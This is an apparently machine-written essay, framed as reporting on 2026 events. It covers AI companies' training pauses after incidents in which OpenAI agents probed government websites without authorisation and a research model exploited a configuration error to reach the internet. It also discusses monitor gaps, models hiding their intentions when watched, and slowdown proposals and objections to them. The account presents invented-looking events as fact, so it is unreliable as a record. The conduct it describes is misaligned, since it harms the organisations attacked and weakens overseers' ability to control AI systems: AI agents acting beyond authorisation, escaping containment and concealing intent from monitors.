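Other cases surfaced late. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed American government sites over the summer. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* cites a Euronews report that Australian government websites were affected too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI was reviewing past activity, so some of these organisations presumably heard long after the event.

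### Whether the repairs held

OpenAI slowed down fairly quickly. Its first pause had ended by the time the company announced it on 18 August, so the pause must have begun within about two weeks of the discovery in July. OpenAI had a second reason to slow down after 7 August, when it concluded that its next model, Astra, might cross the "critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

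Outsiders had little time to judge whether the repairs were good enough. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, published their reports on the July break-in on 26 August. OpenAI restarted its largest run two days later.

The second incident began less than a month after that. A research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, although OpenAI had spent much of August strengthening the barriers around such models. OpenAI reacted much faster this time, containing the incident and pausing training of its most capable models the same day. Before resuming training, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found.

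We mostly have OpenAI's word that these later repairs work. In a pilot review published in October, METR and Redwood reported several more weaknesses, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Stronger barriers and better monitoring also don't change what a model is inclined to do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* notes that OpenAI's own 2025 research found that a model can learn to hide its intentions when it knows it is being watched. This closely resembles Carlsmith's example of the system that learns to tell only undetectable lies. Monitoring is still worth having, but developers who train a model to stop triggering alarms may make it better at evading detection.

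The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best example of correction in 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI found the fault before release and gave up a product because of it. Still, the fault was much like those revealed by the summer's incidents, which suggests that OpenAI had not yet found a lasting remedy.

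If incidents become rare in 2027, it will be hard to know whether training has improved or models have become better at hiding misbehavior. Outside evaluators could help distinguish the two by giving models opportunities to misbehave where they have no reason to suspect a test, though this gets harder as models get better at recognizing tests.

### How much the pauses slowed anything down

The stricter security rules caused "significant costs and delays" to OpenAI's research, according to Help Net Security, and the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI later said that its September pause had put it at a real disadvantage against competitors (Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026)).

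Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of learning from enormous amounts of data, from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI's figures support him, since the median leading model stays on top for only about seven weeks.

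Anthropic has used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. It has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research has continued, which will make up for some of the delay.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is safe enough to continue. Meanwhile, the company released new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The post accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had mentioned the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. This seems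 right, and it suggests that legal penalties for false claims of a pause would be useful, because they would make companies more careful about claiming to have paused.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to the Associated Press in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A major stock index was adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

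The pauses slowed progress only slightly. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. A company moving at twice last year's pace would still advance about 1.8 times as far as it did last year, even if it made no progress for six weeks. OpenAI's two pauses totalled 25 days, about 7 per cent of a year, and neither stopped all of its research.

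No outside rule required any of these pauses. Anthropic had once promised to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy to say it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Nine months later it delayed its next model, even though it says leads in the race are short. To its credit, Anthropic did more than its weakened policy seems to require, but the next delay will again depend on what its managers think at the time.

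The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders in each area of risk report to its head of safety (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026)).

### Proposals to slow down on purpose

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares August 2026 to a motor race under a caution flag, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. He admits that the analogy is imperfect because no formal agreement stops an AI company from overtaking. Most of the proposals that followed are attempts to create such an agreement.

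After the summer's incidents, more than 1,000 technology company employees signed a petition asking the American government to support a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in August that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that his company would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*).

Amodei set out a three-part plan in September. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether companies keep their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, for which the US–China dialogue is at most a beginning. Anthropic committed to the first part at once.

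He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the problems that matter. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are worth studying, and he argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make progress on alignment.

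This would take a far larger slowdown than anything companies have tried. If critical systems are a year away at the present pace, developers would have to halve the pace to gain another year and cut it to a third to gain two. A six-week stop reduces a year's progress by only about 12 per cent. On the other hand, halving Anthropic's pace would only return it to roughly what METR thinks it was a year ago, which sounds much less drastic.

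Extra time also helps only if researchers can use it to solve the problem. Amodei believes they can build AI safely if they are careful enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Recent incidents give some support to both men. Engineers did get faster at catching escapes, but catching a model is easier than making one that doesn't try to escape.

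In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself. It would slow the advance of the most capable models, preferably by forbidding companies to train or deploy models above certain levels of capability until their safeguards had improved to match.

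To slow self-improvement, Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has begun with 14 days. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. The wait would slow Solomonoff's feedback loop, as physical work does, but how much depends heavily on its length. The table shows the most that could happen in a year if the rest of the cycle took no time and each round doubled capability.

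| Waiting period | Rounds per year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | About 67 million-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold |

Training and experiments would slow the loop long before it reached the first figure, so a 14-day wait adds little except in the very fast takeoff that people fear most. Even 90 days leaves room for rapid change. The previous model can keep doing research during the wait, and work on alignment and security is exempt. The company itself has to decide which projects count as safety work, and many could count as both safety and capabilities work. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher.

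UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* says Anthropic paused for 14 days, rather than the 60 to 90 Amodei recommended, because of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei wants a law for the same reason, since a company that waits three months alone could lose its place to one that doesn't.

OpenAI replied the same day with a proposal to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before moving to each new level, starting with people's ability to see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI suggests tracking capability partly by how accurately a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes their results hard to compare. A single measure could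 also miss a hidden threshold of the kind that worried Yudkowsky. Unlike Amodei, OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The White House accord is weaker still. Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It asks companies to monitor their models, including for unintended hacking. Under the accord, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees everything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor or testing method.

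If companies follow the accord, it should make it easier to notice failures and verify fixes. The unverified fixes at OpenAI show why that would be useful. But a company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and none of the four layers limits how fast anyone develops AI.

### The case against slowing down

The most serious objection concerns competition with China. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies lost a year while Chinese companies kept going, most or all of that lead would disappear. The lead would shrink less if Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American advances, because they would have less to copy. Amodei wants to preserve the lead through export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China. These aims conflict, since China has less reason to cooperate with a country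 that is trying to hold it back.

He rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The Chinese government could make the same argument about the United States. Both sides would then have the same reason not to stop, and only a slowdown that both can verify would solve this problem.

American companies also can't easily agree among themselves to slow down. Competitors who promise each other to produce less may be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to the Chinese edition of UA.News. It also reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disagrees with Altman and Amodei about the need to slow down. Nvidia sells the chips, so it would lose orders if their companies trained fewer models.

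Critics suspect that the companies asking for rules have selfish reasons too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that would protect it from competitors. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, observes that slower progress would suit the laboratories financially because each new model costs much more than the last. These motives are plausible, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary. Congress could also reduce the burden on smaller competitors by exempting them. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide which companies those are.

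Delay would also lead to deaths if AI is as useful as Amodei expects. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If slowing AI by a year postponed cures that would save 10 million people a year, the deaths would equal about an eighth of one per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Most people who take that danger seriously would expect a well-used year to reduce it by more. The case for delay is much weaker if a less careful developer takes the lead as a result, because the risk might then rise.

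Trump's opposition is the most immediate obstacle. Three days before he signed the accord, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. He called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but a moral obligation will not stop a company that believes its rivals are about to overtake it. Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in both houses to pass Amodei's speed limits over his veto.
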